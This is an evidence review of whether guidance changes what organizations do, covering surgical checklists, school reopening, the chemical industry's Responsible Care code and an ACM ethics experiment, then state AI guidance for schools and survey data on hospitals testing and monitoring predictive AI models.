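A surgical safety checklist takes little more than a few minutes of a team's time. In a 2009 study, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths in the hospital from 1.5% to 0.8% after hospitals introduced the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist. Thousands of hospitals adopted it. Ontario's health ministry encouraged every hospital to use a checklist and, from July 2010, required hospitals to report publicly how often they did so, which made its policy stronger than pure guidance.

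*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations in the months before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with 106,370 afterwards. Deaths within 30 days or during the hospital stay fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. A later analysis of about 29,000 operations on children in Ontario also found no significant change in complications.

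Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from the summer of 2010 onwards. The main reason for caution about those figures is that they were self-reported, as The Hospitalist noted in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Often, a nurse in the same operating room recorded whether the team had completed the checklist. In one Dutch hospital, teams fully completed only 39% of checklists after the hospital made them mandatory.

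The results could reflect paper compliance, with staff ticking the boxes without having the conversations they were meant to record. The checklist may also do less good than the 2009 study suggested. Staff in that study knew that researchers were watching, and people often work more carefully when observed. The Ontario data can't separate these explanations, because nobody independently watched the operations.

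In the Dutch data, patients whose teams completed the whole checklist had far lower odds of dying than patients treated before its introduction, while those whose teams skipped it did no better than before. Teams presumably skip checklists more often in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die, and Urbach and colleagues think such selection probably explains much of the pattern.

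Their own study is also a before-and-after comparison, so it could have missed a benefit if something else got worse over the same period. They consider this unlikely because surgical results tend to improve over time. Some doctors who had helped to introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the study's methods and conclusions in an article published by Longwoods, and worried that the study would do patients a disservice. Their objection is reasonable insofar as the result supports only limited conclusions. The confidence interval rules out the near-halving of deaths that had made the checklist famous, but it is compatible with anything from about a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more, and a reduction of a fifth would be a good result for a one-page checklist.

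### School reopening during the pandemic

Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial of guidance to school districts. The nearest large-scale evidence comes from the fall of 2020, when every American district had to decide whether to teach in person, remotely or in a mix of the two. Health authorities and researchers had published plenty of advice. The Harvard Global Health Institute, for example, set thresholds based on daily new COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people. It advised general stay-at-home orders above 25 cases, and said communities with between 1 and 25 could give priority to reopening schools if they could do so safely.

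CRPE, a center that studies public education, compared districts' plans with those thresholds and concluded that politics, not science, was driving many of them (*Politics, not science, driving many school opening plans*). The fullest study, *Politics, Markets, and Pandemics* (2021), found that local partisanship and vested interests best explained how far schools reopened. Strong teachers' unions and competition from Catholic schools also mattered. The study covered nearly 10,000 districts, according to the researchers' summary in Education Next, *Remote or In-Person Reopening Decisions Are Linked to Trump 2016 Vote Share*. Boston College's *Politics and school reopenings* reports that 53% of the districts began with a mixture of remote and in-person teaching, 24% remotely and 23% fully in person.

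Researchers at Michigan State University found a similar pattern. Districts in heavily Republican counties were nearly 1.8 times more likely to offer teaching in person, with battleground counties in the middle (MSUToday, 2021). Governors of both parties ordered schools to close in the spring of 2020 and left the decision to districts in the fall, so the partisan split among districts appeared once they had a choice.

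The studies cannot quite show that districts ignored guidance, because they measure whether decisions tracked infection rates, not whether districts followed a particular document. Education Week (2020) pointed out that reopening guidance differed considerably between states and that some had issued none. It also asked whether hospitalizations or deaths would have been a better measure than cases. The national study covers only districts' initial plans. Studies that followed districts through the rest of the school year more often found that local health conditions played some part, although partisanship remained the more reliable predictor of how schools opened in the fall.

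Guidance also works badly when readers distrust its author. Brookings' *School reopening plans linked to politics rather than public health* argued during the pandemic that advice from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had become so politicized that it "now lacks credibility." Reopening was unusually contentious, and most guidance to schools attracts much less attention. The pandemic is therefore better evidence about contested guidance, such as whether students should use AI at all, than about routine advice, such as keeping students' names out of a chatbot.

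### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. As public opinion of chemical companies worsened, the main American trade association created a program called Responsible Care in 1989. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, and they assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it. By the late 1990s the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

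King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the program on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using emissions that plants reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated how dirty each plant was for its type:

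Relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size and industry

Companies that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved no faster than nonmembers. In the simplest model, they improved more slowly, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, that gap was no longer statistically significant. They therefore advise caution about saying that the program did harm, but are more confident that it did no good.

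Across the whole industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Without the comparison with nonmembers, a trade association could have wrongly cited that fall as proof that its code was working. King and Lenox also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. Because plants with fewer than ten full-time employees did not have to report, the study provides little evidence about the smallest firms.

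Later studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership increased pollution but reduced accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* used instrumental variables to deal with self-selection and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar nonmembers instead lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants.

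This gap between methods is a reason not to rely on either number, but the direction of the effect is still plausible. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and damages the whole industry's reputation, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Companies may have followed the parts of the code that served their own interests.

### A code of ethics for software developers

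Of these studies, the closest to AI is about people who write software. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this claim with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*

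Participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told a random half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, such as deciding how much data to collect about users. Most of the situations were based on real dilemmas that developers had posted online. The code made no statistically significant difference to their choices in any of the 11, for students or professionals.

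This result makes it doubtful that showing developers a code of ethics once will transform their decisions. It doesn't prove that such codes are useless, although people often cite it as proof. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 27 percentage points or more on a question that otherwise divided people evenly. It would have missed an effect as large as that of audit and feedback. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, and some of the situations were too easy to leave room for improvement. The experiment measured only what people said they would do after reading the code once, and several earlier experiments in other fields had found that codes reduced unethical choices.

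An incidental finding may be more useful. Nineteen students recognized one of the situations as the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. None of them said they would write such software, a significant difference from the students who did not mention the scandal. But knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and students who follow the news may simply be more scrupulous. An inexpensive experiment could test whether a vivid case works better than a list of principles.

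### What separated the successes from the failures

The evidence is strongest for feedback on a person's own work. Cochrane found larger effects when the data described an individual instead of a team, when the comparison was with top performers or a benchmark, and when there was plenty of room to improve. Comparison with the average of all peers showed no such advantage. Feedback also had larger effects when it involved a local champion the recipient already knew, which fits the 1991 trial. Oddly, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. Most of these patterns come from comparing different trials, so they are weaker evidence than the trials' own results.

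Naming a concrete action also helps. Feedback had more effect when it came with a plan for improving, and "offer this patient a trial of labor" is easier to act on than a principle in a code of ethics. But the surgical checklist was also concrete, and Ontario's hospitals saw no clear improvement in outcomes after adopting it. Most of the studies that came closest to the original results added extensive team training or used a much longer checklist covering care from admission to discharge.

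The case for sanctions is less certain. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a program run by the American nuclear power industry. One scholar judged the nuclear program highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Its organizers could report a bad plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programs rely on impartial checks on compliance and on either pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation. The nuclear program offers some support for sanctions, but it is a single case from an industry with few companies, little competition and a powerful regulator.

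Responsible Care later adopted half of this approach when, from 2005, it required members to obtain certification from an independent third party. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with nonmembers among 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no discernible effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities. One possible reason is that the original codes specified management practices but let companies set their own emissions targets, so an auditor could confirm that a company had a pollution program without checking whether it polluted less.

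## Has AI guidance changed what schools do?

AI guidance has changed what states and school districts publish, but it is much less clear that it has changed teaching. Most state education departments now have guidance on AI, and most districts report having some guidelines, yet fewer than one in five teachers report receiving any formal guidance on using AI at work. Almost all of this evidence comes from surveys, so, like the Ontario obstetricians' reports of their own cesarean rates, it may not match what people actually do. Unlike those reports, the survey answers have not been checked against records.

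### What the states published

Oregon's education department published the first state guidance on AI in schools in August 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's release. Two years later, 27 states had guidance, according to Ballotpedia's *AI guidance issued by state departments of education*. By May 2026, 36 education departments had it, including Puerto Rico's, as Langreo (2026) reports in *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem*.

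*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest analysis of these documents. It also counts 36, even though Illinois had added its guidance since May, probably because it leaves out documents written outside the state's education department, such as a university's guidance for Arizona. The documents total 1,539 pages, ranging from two for Hawaii to 408 for Illinois.

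All but one of the documents cover data privacy and academic integrity, where the writers could draw on existing laws and school rules. Thirty-three mention teacher training, but they generally don't explain who should provide it, what it should cover or how it would fit into a teacher's week. Only 20 include a roadmap or timeline, and 17 discuss funding. Twelve directly address the technology staff who would probably have to vet the tools. These figures show only whether a document mentions a topic, so one sentence on training counts as much as a chapter.

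Some states offer more practical guidance. Ohio has a model policy that a district can adopt, and Montana, Michigan and North Carolina supply scoring sheets for judging vendors. Alabama's template commits a district to keeping a register that lists AI systems that don't comply with the NIST framework or the law and names the people responsible for dealing with the risks.

Much of the rest is borrowed. Twenty-eight of the documents cite TeachAI, an initiative that the nonprofit Code.org helped launch. Wyoming uses TeachAI's template word for word, and Utah and West Virginia adapt it. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts this sort of resemblance. Copying isn't necessarily a bad decision, since a small state department with no AI specialist might well do worse on its own. But it means the 36 documents represent fewer than 36 separate attempts to work out what schools need.

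State agencies also seem more willing to give advice than practical help. Harrison, Pangelinan and Dusseault (2026), in *Leading Through Uncertainty*, surveyed 29 agency staff in November 2025. Twenty-seven said their state had communicated a vision for AI in education or planned to, but only 12 of 28 said it had helped districts with purchasing or prices or planned to. The respondents volunteered and were already working on AI, so the typical state has probably done less.

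### From the state to the district

District AI policies have spread quickly. CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, surveyed 607 such leaders between January and March 2026 for its *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026). It found that 79% of districts had guidelines on AI, up from 57% a year earlier. The share with a new policy specifically about AI doubled from 19% to 38%.

State guidance and AI use were both spreading during this period, and a district whose students are handing in chatbot essays has a reason to write a policy whether or not its state issues guidance. Separating these causes would require comparing districts in states with guidance to districts in states without it. The closest thing to such a comparison is *Study: The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education* (Britten, 2026), which examined the public documents of 122 districts and schools in 38 states.

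In that sample, 63% of the districts and schools were in states with official guidance, but only 19 (15.6% of the whole sample) referred to state guidance in their own policies. Even if all 19 were in those states, about three-quarters of those with state guidance available did not mention it. The count probably understates the guidance's influence, since a district can copy from a model policy without acknowledging it. Some of the local policies may also be older than the state's guidance.

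Britten also placed each policy on a five-level scale, from actively encouraging AI to banning it, and found that districts in states with guidance were not reliably more "progressive" than the rest. This is weak evidence that guidance has no effect, because the sample was not random and the article gives no average for the two groups. The scale also measures enthusiasm for AI, not whether districts follow advice. In July 2026, for example, Oklahoma issued guidance that restricted the use of AI to grade or discipline students, according to Chalkbeat's *Illinois teachers get guidance on how to use AI in schools* (2026). A district that tightened its rules to match would score as less progressive, even though it had followed the guidance.

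District leaders do at least want guidance. Between 55% and 69% of CoSN's respondents, depending on the topic, wanted non-binding recommendations from their state, and no more than 18% wanted formal requirements on any topic. Their reasons included the fear that a state would impose requirements without funding them. Their answers fit Parrillo's guess that most organizations welcome guidance most of the time. Leaders may also find recommendations easier to welcome because they are free to ignore them.

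### Why 79% of districts and 18% of teachers can both be right

In February and March 2026, Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation asked 2,069 public school teachers what guidance school administrators had given them on using AI for ten work tasks, such as grading and preparing lessons. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports that just 18% had received formal guidance, such as a written policy, on any of the tasks. Another 48% had received only informal guidance, such as a conversation or a shared understanding among staff, and 34% had received none.

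Principals' answers fall between those in the other two surveys. *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) surveyed 1,254 principals at public and private schools and found that 58% had no written policy on generative AI. All three surveys took place within a few months of one another, so change over time does not explain the differences.

| Who answered | When | What they reported | Share |
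|---|---|---|---|
| District technology leaders (CoSN) | January–March 2026 | AI guidelines of any kind | 79% |
| District technology leaders (CoSN) | January–March 2026 | A new policy specific to AI | 38% |
| Principals (Campos and Singleton) | December 2025–February 2026 | A written AI policy | At most 42% |
| Teachers (Ash and Senseman) | February–March 2026 | Formal guidance on at least one of ten tasks | 18% |

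Part of the gap comes from what each survey counted. CoSN counted a district as having guidelines if it had changed any of several policies to cover AI. The most common change was to the acceptable-use policy, the general rules for using school computers and networks, and it could be as small as an added paragraph. Gallup asked about teachers' own work. A rule against students handing in chatbot essays would count in CoSN's survey, but a teacher answering Gallup's might not think of it. Such rules are common. In Britten's sample, 65% of the policy documents were mainly for students, and only one organization had a policy mainly for staff.

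The surveys also count different things. CoSN counts districts, so one with three schools counts as much as Chicago, whereas Gallup counts individual teachers. This difference probably doesn't help explain the gap. If large districts are more likely to have guidelines, then more than 79% of teachers work in a district that has them.

Differences in who answered the surveys may have widened the gap further. Gallup drew its teachers from a nationally representative panel, while CoSN emailed its survey to technology leaders, and those with something to report may have been more likely to respond. The principals' survey has a similar problem, since the researchers drew on a list of more than 70,000 schools and fewer than 2% are in the final sample. They weighted the answers to resemble schools nationally, but weighting can't correct for differences in principals' interest in AI that the survey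 didn't measure.

Still, some of the gap is probably real. If 100 teachers were spread across districts in line with CoSN's figures, 38 would work in a district with a policy specifically about AI, but only 18 would report any formal guidance. Even if all 18 were among those 38, the other 20 would work under an AI policy without knowing of any formal guidance on their own work. This estimate is crude because it combines two different samples, and neither survey asked a district's leaders and its teachers the same questions. A survey that did would show how many policies never reach teachers.

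The gap is smaller where the same organization surveyed both groups. In spring 2025 surveys by the research organization RAND, 45% of principals reported policies on AI, while 34% of teachers reported one on academic integrity, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026). RAND still asked the two groups different questions, so these results don't settle how much the definitions matter.

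Some teachers in Gallup's survey may have received a policy by email in August and forgotten it by February. A forgotten policy would do little more to change practice than one they never received.

Guidance that reaches teachers often leaves the decision to them. Among those who had received formal or informal guidance on using AI to grade work, 54% said it neither encouraged nor discouraged them. Only 10% said it discouraged them, though this was a higher share than for any other task. Fewer than one teacher in ten had formal guidance on any particular task.

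Still, informal guidance may be more effective than it sounds. The opinion leaders who lowered Ontario's cesarean rate worked largely through personal contact, and a trusted colleague who explains why teachers should keep students' names out of a chatbot may have more effect than a PDF. But colleagues can also spread bad advice. Gallup's figures don't show what teachers told one another, or whether any of it came from the state.

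Only eight of the 36 state documents address students directly. Memon and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,017 teenagers by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media, which found that 70% used AI for schoolwork and 35% did not understand their school's rules about it.

### What teachers learn in training

Training is the most likely way for a policy to reach a classroom, and it has become much more common. RAND found that 23% of districts had trained teachers on AI by fall 2023 and 48% by fall 2024 (Banerji, 2025, *More Teachers Than Ever Before Are Trained on AI*). If the remaining districts kept to their plans, nearly three-quarters would have done so by fall 2025. Later surveys suggest that this projection was about right, although they asked different questions. In Campos and Singleton's survey, about 64% of principals said their staff had received some training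 by June 2025, and 70% of districts in CoSN's survey had a training initiative for teaching staff in early 2026.

All these figures count a district or school as training its teachers even if few teachers attended. RAND also interviewed 14 district leaders, and 13 of them had made the training voluntary. Some ran daylong sessions, while others sent short tips by email. One leader explained, "I am not trying to push AI with my people." Voluntary sessions presumably attract teachers who are already curious about AI and miss some of those who use it carelessly.

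The content of the training also matters. CoSN asked about training in the use of AI tools, and RAND's interviews suggested that most early sessions aimed to make teachers comfortable with the technology, though some leaders did cover its limitations. A teacher could attend a session, learn to make better worksheets with a chatbot and hear nothing about protecting students' data. That training would change practice without bringing it closer to what the state recommended.

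### Poorer schools get less guidance

In spring 2024, RAND researchers asked 3,631 public school principals whether their school or district had provided any guidance on AI, and 18% said yes (Kaufman, Woo and colleagues, *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*). The figure was 25% in the least poor schools, where fewer than a quarter of students qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, and 13% in the poorest, where at least three-quarters did. The poorest schools were also less likely to be working on a policy.

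There was a similar gap in training that fall, when 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts. In a more recent study, Campos and Singleton combined seven measures into an index of how far a school had integrated AI, including written policy, training, teachers' use of AI and AI tutoring software. Schools whose students were one standard deviation more disadvantaged scored 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations lower. That difference is fairly small, but the index covers much more than guidance, so we can't tell from it whether the 2024 gap has narrowed. In Gallup's 2026 survey, teachers in higher-income schools were still somewhat more likely to receive guidance, most of it informal.

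The researchers also found that principals' beliefs about AI, their budgets and the obstacles they reported explained almost none of the gap. District size accounted for about 36% of it, and spending per pupil added little. This fits the idea that organizations follow guidance partly because they employ someone whose job is to read it. A district with 40,000 students can afford that employee more easily than one with 900, even if both spend the same per student.

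Charter schools scored 0.23 to 0.33 standard deviations below traditional public schools on the index, and private schools scored 0.39 to 0.44 below. These schools have more freedom but often have no district office to draft a policy or organize training for them. Some may want less AI, which would also lower their scores. The researchers offered randomly chosen principals different payments for answering, and the gaps were similar whatever the payment, so they are less likely to be a result of who chose to respond.

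### Guidance as permission

In schools, guidance may serve as permission to use AI just as often as it serves as a restraint. In May 2026, Streator Township High School in Illinois had no formal guidance on AI. Nick McGurk, an assistant principal, told Langreo that district leaders were waiting for the state board of education, and perhaps the federal government, because they did not want to write a full policy and then have to start again. Ray Yanek, who teaches English there, said the lack of guidance kept some colleagues from experimenting because they didn't know what was acceptable.

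Streator was not unusual. Bellwether (2025), which surveyed 102 school system leaders in the fall of 2024, found that many were waiting to adopt an AI policy. A technology coach quoted by Education Week (2025) attributed the delay to "a fear of doing it 'wrong'" or of setting a precedent that might need revising.

Illinois published its 408 pages of guidance on July 9, 2026, ending the wait for districts there. The guidance includes templates and case studies but no model policy ready to adopt, as Illinois Lawyer Now points out in *ISBE Has Issued 408 Pages of AI Guidance* (2026). A district that had waited to avoid doing the work twice still had most of it to do. In *ISBE Releases Statewide Guidance on Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2026), the Illinois State Board of Education promises further guidance for particular jobs during the school year, which could give a cautious district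 a reason to keep waiting.

Louisiana published its guidance in August 2024. Justin Wax, the principal of Denham Springs Junior High, said it helped staff see which uses were acceptable without having to ask. He thinks clear rules free people more than they restrict them, and that a teacher's question becomes "whether I want to use this, not whether I can." This is one principal's opinion, and his teachers might describe it differently.

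Gallup's data lend some support to the idea that formal guidance encourages teachers to use AI. Among teachers with formal guidance on using AI to make materials for students, 69% said it encouraged them to do so, compared with 51% of those with informal guidance. However, schools that like AI may also be quicker to write policies about it, so the policy may not be what encourages the teachers.

If guidance often works as permission, its first effect on practice may be that cautious teachers start using AI. That would be a success if the state wanted to save teachers time, but if it mainly wanted to protect students' data, the guidance might have led more people to handle that data with AI while doing little to make them careful.

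### Following guidance into the classroom

Nobody seems to have published a study of how state guidance affects what teachers do in class. Memon and colleagues leave the question to future research, and the surveys of districts, principals and teachers mostly measure whether a policy exists or whether people use AI.

The growth of AI use is poor evidence that guidance has changed what schools do. Principals in Campos and Singleton's survey recalled that teachers were using AI in about 20% of schools by June 2023, before any state had published guidance, and in 90% by June 2025. Their memories may be unreliable, but it is fairly clear that teachers generally started using AI before policies and training were introduced. Guidance is mostly meant to influence how teachers use AI, for example whether they check its output or remove students' names, and these surveys don't measure that.

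Researchers could still find out, because states published their guidance at different times. A difference-in-differences study could test whether the share of teachers who remove students' names before using a chatbot rose faster in states that had just issued guidance than in states still without any. That comparison gets harder as more states issue guidance. Logs from chatbots that districts license would be better evidence than teachers' own reports, though they would miss teachers' use of personal accounts.

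The evidence on outcomes is even less direct. Stanford SCALE's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* describes the causal evidence on AI in American schools as thin but growing, and that evidence concerns the tools, not guidance about them. It suggests that how students use AI matters, since systems that supply complete answers tend to reduce learning. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Campos and Singleton describe, some students received an AI tutor and others received a version with guardrails to discourage them from using it as a substitute for learning. The guardrails changed the tutor's effect by changing how students used it. They were part of the software, so they did not depend on a teacher or student having read a policy.

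## Has AI guidance changed how hospitals test and monitor AI?

Hospitals report testing more of their AI models than before, but almost all of the increase came from hospitals in larger systems, and no study has shown that guidance caused it. The evidence is better than for schools because a national survey asks hospitals about a specific practice, not only about policies or committees. But the survey relies on hospitals' own reports, and its published results on testing stop a year before the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI issued their guidance in September 2025.

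### What guidance asks for, and why models fail locally

The most demanding part of that guidance is local evaluation, which means testing a tool on the hospital's own patients before and after deployment. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* explains that a good result on a generic dataset does not replace this testing.

A model trained on one group of patients may misjudge another. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating healthcare AI, attributes most failures of predictive performance to differences between the two groups. Its example is a model from Epic, the leading vendor of electronic health records, that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an external test, the model's AUROC was 0.63, far below the advertised figure. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher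 risk score to a random patient who develops the condition than to a random patient who does not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

Even if a model distinguishes patients who will develop sepsis from those who won't equally well in every hospital, its alerts can be much less useful where sepsis is rare. Suppose it flags 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it produces 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so nearly half are correct. In a hospital where only 20 of every 1,000 do, it produces 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones. About six in seven alerts are then wrong, and nurses may start to ignore them all.

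A test for bias repeats the calculation for different groups of patients, for example to see whether false alarms are more common for one race than another. Monitoring means repeating these tests over time.

Testing and monitoring AI is harder in a small hospital, even when its staff are willing. If the hospital treats 20 patients with sepsis in a year and the model catches 16 of them, the model's true success rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. Dividing those 20 patients by race would leave too few in each group for a useful comparison.

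### Hospitals test more of their models

The main evidence comes from the American Hospital Association's yearly information technology survey. ONC, the federal health IT office, funds the survey and compared two years of answers in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). Predictive AI here means a model that classifies people or gives them a risk score, such as a patient's chance of returning to the hospital or missing an appointment.

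The association sent the survey to every hospital's chief executive and asked that the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer, answer it. The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. ONC weighted the answers so that the responding hospitals resembled the national mix in size, ownership, location and other characteristics. The percentages below cover only hospitals that used predictive AI.

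| What hospitals reported | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested any models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested any models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Monitored all or most models after deployment | Not asked | 58% |
| Monitored any models after deployment | Not asked | 79% |

The share of hospitals testing at least one model barely changed. Testing became more thorough, probably because hospitals that already tested some of their models began to test most of them. That can be a small change, since a hospital that had tested two of its four models could move from "some" to "most" by testing a third or switching off an untested one.

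A few large organizations may also account for some of the rise. Among for-profit hospitals, the figures for accuracy and bias matched each other in both years (85% in 2023 and 83% in 2024), which suggests that a few chains gave the same answers for many hospitals. About 1,600 hospitals answered these questions in 2024, so a chain with 80 of them could raise the national figure by about five percentage points by changing one answer for all its hospitals.

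### Why other studies give different figures

News reports more often quote a study that Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues published in Health Affairs in January 2025. It found that 61% of the hospitals that used models evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% did so for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

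Nong's team and ONC used the same 2023 survey, and both counted 1,696 hospitals with models. Nong's team almost certainly counted only hospitals that tested all or most of their models, because the team's percentages are close to ONC's figures for those hospitals (63% and 44%) and far from ONC's figures for hospitals that tested any (80% and 73%). The remaining two-point gap on accuracy could be because the two groups weighted responses or handled missing answers differently.

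Two accounts of these results omit or misstate such details. The university's announcement, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025), reported that less than half of hospitals had evaluated their models for bias, although nearly three-quarters had evaluated at least one model for bias. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* applies the percentages to 2,425 hospitals "using predictive models," but that is the whole sample, including hospitals with no models. As shares of the whole sample, the figures would be about 40% for accuracy and 29% for bias.

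*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) gives a second set of figures for 2024, which also counts hospitals whose models run outside their records system. In this wider group, 66% tested most or all of their models for accuracy, 53% tested them for bias and 53% monitored them. Most hospitals either did all three for most of their models (47%) or did none of them (33%). A hospital with a testing program can presumably add a bias check with little extra work, while one without has to set up a program first.

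### What a hospital may mean by "tested"

The survey asked what share of a hospital's models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system." This wording is broad enough that a rural hospital could answer "all" if analysts had tested the models only on patients at its system's main hospital 100 miles away, and those results may not hold for the rural hospital's own patients. The question also doesn't cover who did the testing or how well they did it, so a vendor's brief check on a few hundred old records would count as much as a year-long trial.

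In 2024, 15% of respondents answered "don't know" about testing for accuracy, 21% about testing for bias and 18% about monitoring. Only about 3% said that nobody had tested for accuracy, and 5% for bias, if ONC's totals include the "don't know" answers, as they seem to. A chief information officer may not have heard about a test that the cardiology department ran. But if the person who knows most about a hospital's IT can't say whether anyone has checked its models for bias, nobody is likely to be acting on the results.

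Nobody has compared these answers with hospitals' own records of testing. Ontario's obstetricians sincerely overstated how often they followed the cesarean guideline, and hospitals may be doing the same, which is a reason to treat the levels as upper estimates. Overstatement alone would not produce a rise between two years unless hospitals had learned in the meantime which answers sound good. They could have learned this from discussion of responsible AI, which had grown a lot by 2024.

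ONC also asked who was accountable for evaluating models. Two-thirds of hospitals (66%) named a special committee or task force, and only 3% named nobody from the list. Somewhat more hospitals named a committee than monitored most of their models (58%), as Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict, though the gap is modest. As in schools, there may be a wider gap between the governance that managers report and what staff know about it. Healthcare Dive cites a report by the publisher Wolters Kluwer in which just 27% of clinicians said they knew how their organization was handling AI governance.

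### Who tests

Hospitals differ widely, which the national averages don't show. This table counts a hospital as testing only if it tested all or most of its models, and the testing percentages again cover only hospitals that used predictive AI.

| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI, 2024 | Tested for accuracy, 2023 → 2024 | Tested for bias, 2023 → 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System member | 86% | 66% → 76% | 46% → 62% |
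| Independent | 37% | 44% → 41% | 30% → 31% |
| 400 or more beds | 96% | 65% → 74% | 45% → 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 61% → 65% | 41% → 52% |
| Urban | 81% | 65% → 75% | 47% → 61% |
| Rural | 56% | 57% → 60% | 37% → 50% |
| Leading records vendor | 90% | 69% → 80% | 45% → 64% |
| Other records vendors | 50% | 53% → 52% | 42% → 45% |

The rise came from hospitals that belong to systems, while independent hospitals stayed about where they were. Rural hospitals tested less than urban ones, as expected given their shortage of compliance staff and analysts, but the gap between independent hospitals and system members was more than twice as wide. The reason may be that a rural hospital in a system can use the system's analysts, while an independent hospital has to find its own. This is a guess, because the published figures do not separate rural hospitals in systems from independent rural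 hospitals.

Independent hospitals that used predictive AI were less likely than system members to report testing most of it for accuracy, but a smaller share of them used it. As a result, the share of all hospitals that used predictive AI without reporting such testing was similar in the two groups. It was about 21% of system members (86% used predictive AI, and 24% of those did not report such testing) and about 22% of independent hospitals (37% and 59%). The share among independent hospitals will rise if they adopt AI faster than they learn to test it.

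Nong's team found that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them, which is unsurprising because both take the same skills. Hospitals with higher profit margins also tested more. Nong worries that poorer hospitals buy models "off the shelf" that developers may have designed for very different patients, so the hospitals with the most reason to test are the least able to. But in-house development can't explain the rise in testing, because the share of hospitals with self-developed models fell from 54% to 50% between the two surveys.

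A hospital's records vendor also seems to matter. Hospitals using the market leader reported much more testing in 2024 than in 2023, while those using other vendors reported hardly any increase. The leader may supply better testing tools, or it may just have more large hospital systems as customers.

Hospitals were also more likely to test their models if they used them to predict risks for inpatients than if they used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong and her colleagues suggest that hospitals may wrongly think administrative tools are less risky, but the Joint Commission's guidance allows less frequent checks on such tools. Both positions are defensible, since a hospital can check a billing tool less often without leaving it unchecked. But billing tools are the least tested kind and also among the fastest growing. The share of model-using hospitals that used predictive AI for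 billing rose from 36% to 61% in a single year.

### Generative AI has spread faster than the evidence on testing

The newest survey, which ran from April to October 2025, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that the most common use is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes, which 73% of hospitals had. They found that 69% used predictive AI. This figure is not directly comparable with the previous year's 71%, because the survey's questions about it changed and they counted "don't know" answers as non-use.

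They give no figures on testing. It is also less clear how to test a note-writing tool. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with what happened to the patient, but a drafted note can be wrong in many ways, and a doctor has to check it against the conversation to find the errors. Everson and colleagues say the science of ensuring that generative AI is accurate, fair and safe is still emerging.

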